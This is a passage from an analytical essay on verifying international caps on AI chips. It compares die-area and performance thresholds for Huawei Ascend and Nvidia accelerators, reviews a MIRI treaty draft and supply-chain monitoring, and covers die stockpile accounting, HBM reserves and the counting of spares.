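A cap could use the same presumption by counting every advanced logic die when it leaves the fab and subtracting it once the maker proves that it went into something other than an accelerator. This would cover unpackaged stockpiles, but dies would have to be subtracted quickly. One million phone processors the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020 have a total area of 137 million mm², as much as the compute dies of about 103,000 Ascend 910Cs. If inspectors took a year to confirm that the processors were in phones, those dies could use up much of a country's allowance.

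### How treaty drafts follow the hardware

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted treaties that control installed hardware by performance. *Article II* of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders, covers any networked group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. It sets the H100's TPP at 15,840, so the limit is a total TPP of 253,440. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or they work on tasks together.

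Twenty Ascend 910Cs or six B200s stay below this limit. The 910Cs contain about 26,600 mm² of compute dies and the B200s between 9,600 and 10,300 mm². The treaty draft would therefore let a country with Huawei's chips keep more than 2.5 times as much compute silicon in an uncovered group as a country with Nvidia's. An area cap would allow both the same amount. The performance measure also makes it unnecessary to decide which dies count, since I/O dies and interposers have no TPP.

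A loose compute die can't be tested for performance until it is packaged, so the treaty's drafters also want to monitor production. In notes to the treaty, If Anyone Builds It suggests starting by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, and later packaging, testing and server assembly, along with the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. According to the notes, this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, most AI chips come from two or three of its plants, and two or three companies dominate HBM.

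But Huawei's supply chain is largely outside that group. SMIC makes Ascend dies without extreme ultraviolet machines, and CXMT is expanding its HBM production. Inspectors would need access to both companies. They may also find the accelerators harder to recognise than the notes suggest, because the notes propose distinguishing AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, and the Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM. Inspectors could still identify it by its matrix arithmetic units, the other sign in the notes.

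The treaty draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at 28 nm or finer, which includes some planar silicon that the US definition of die area leaves out. A 28 nm I/O die would therefore count as an advanced computer chip, but it is less clear whether it would also be an "AI chip", because the draft limits that term to circuits designed mainly for AI and leaves the precise definition to an annex.

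The notes suggest banning all production of new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. Inspectors would still have to work out what each die is for, to confirm that the remaining fabs make only other chips.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early study of how to verify limits on AI training, also combines checks on installed chips with supply-chain monitoring. Firmware on each chip would record evidence of how the chip had been used, and the monitoring would stop anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips. The firmware checks need the monitoring because a bare die in storage runs no firmware.

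### Unpackaged stockpiles

Inspectors could keep accounts of loose dies much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. At the end of each period, the number of dies in storage should be:

expected stock = opening stock + dies delivered by fabs + imports – dies packaged – dies scrapped – exports

Suppose Huawei starts a year with 200,000 dies for the 910C, receives 500,000, packages 400,000 and scraps 30,000, with no imports or exports. It should have 270,000 left. If inspectors find 250,000, the missing 20,000 would be enough for 10,000 accelerators. But a 5 per cent error in the number of delivered dies would be 25,000, more than the shortfall. Inspectors would need accurate yield records before they could treat a gap of this size as evidence of cheating.

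The opening stock of unpackaged dies matters most when a cap first takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025 contain 1.5 million compute dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used about 1.9 million dies. If SemiAnalysis is right that Huawei received 2.9 million from TSMC, about a million could have been left over, and more if some of the accelerators contained SMIC dies. The two estimates come from different analysts and may not be fully consistent.

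A million dies would nearly cover the 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, again allowing for failures. A cap that counted only new fab output from the start of 2026 could have missed most of that year's 910C production. To avoid this, a treaty would have to require each country to declare its unpackaged dies at the start. Past wafer orders would help inspectors check the declaration, but Sophgo's orders did not name Huawei.

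### Huawei's foreign memory

Huawei's stock of Samsung HBM raises the same difficulty for any cap that includes memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had 2.8 million stacks left at the end of 2025, which would contain between 2.1 and 2.8 billion mm² of silicon if every layer counts.

A limit on Chinese memory fabs would not count these memory stacks because Samsung made them, and a limit on new imports would not count them because Chinese companies had already bought them. If the cap counted memory at the packaging plant, each stack would count when Huawei used it, but a large reserve would stay outside the total until then.

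Memory can also leave a package after inspectors have counted it. SemiAnalysis reported that some of Samsung's HBM reached China in packages that a Taiwanese design company had built around a cheap 16 nm logic die, with weak solder that made the memory easy to remove. Inspectors counting at the first packaging plant would have recorded a non-planar logic die and assigned the memory to a product that existed only to carry it. If Huawei then put the stacks into 910Cs, a count at the second packaging stage would include the same memory again.

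Failed packages could be another source of stacks. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about 1.5 million of the stacks that Huawei had used by the end of 2025 are in failed packages, and the calculation treats them as lost. If Huawei recovered them all undamaged, they would supply about 150,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Full recovery is unlikely because manufacturers usually fill the narrow gaps under the dies with resin, which makes the dies hard to remove without damage.

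### Spares and replacements

Data centres keep spare accelerators to replace ones that fail. A count of installed systems would leave the spares out, so an operator could label a large reserve as spares and install it later. Counting accelerators at packaging would include spares from the start, which is simpler and removes the incentive to mislabel other accelerators as spares.

If a failed accelerator counts toward the cap forever, a country's working hardware will shrink as chips break. If the country can replace it without using more of its allowance, someone has to verify that the old one is out of use, because its memory or one of its two compute dies may still work. The safest condition for a replacement is that the country destroys the whole package while inspectors watch, as arms-reduction treaties have required for missiles.

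Serial numbers would help with double counting and replacements. Manufacturers already burn an identifier into fuses on many logic dies during testing. If inspectors recorded it at the fab, they could recognise the same die later in a data centre or a returned package. But they would have to power up the die to read the identifier, and trust the fab not to give two dies the same one.
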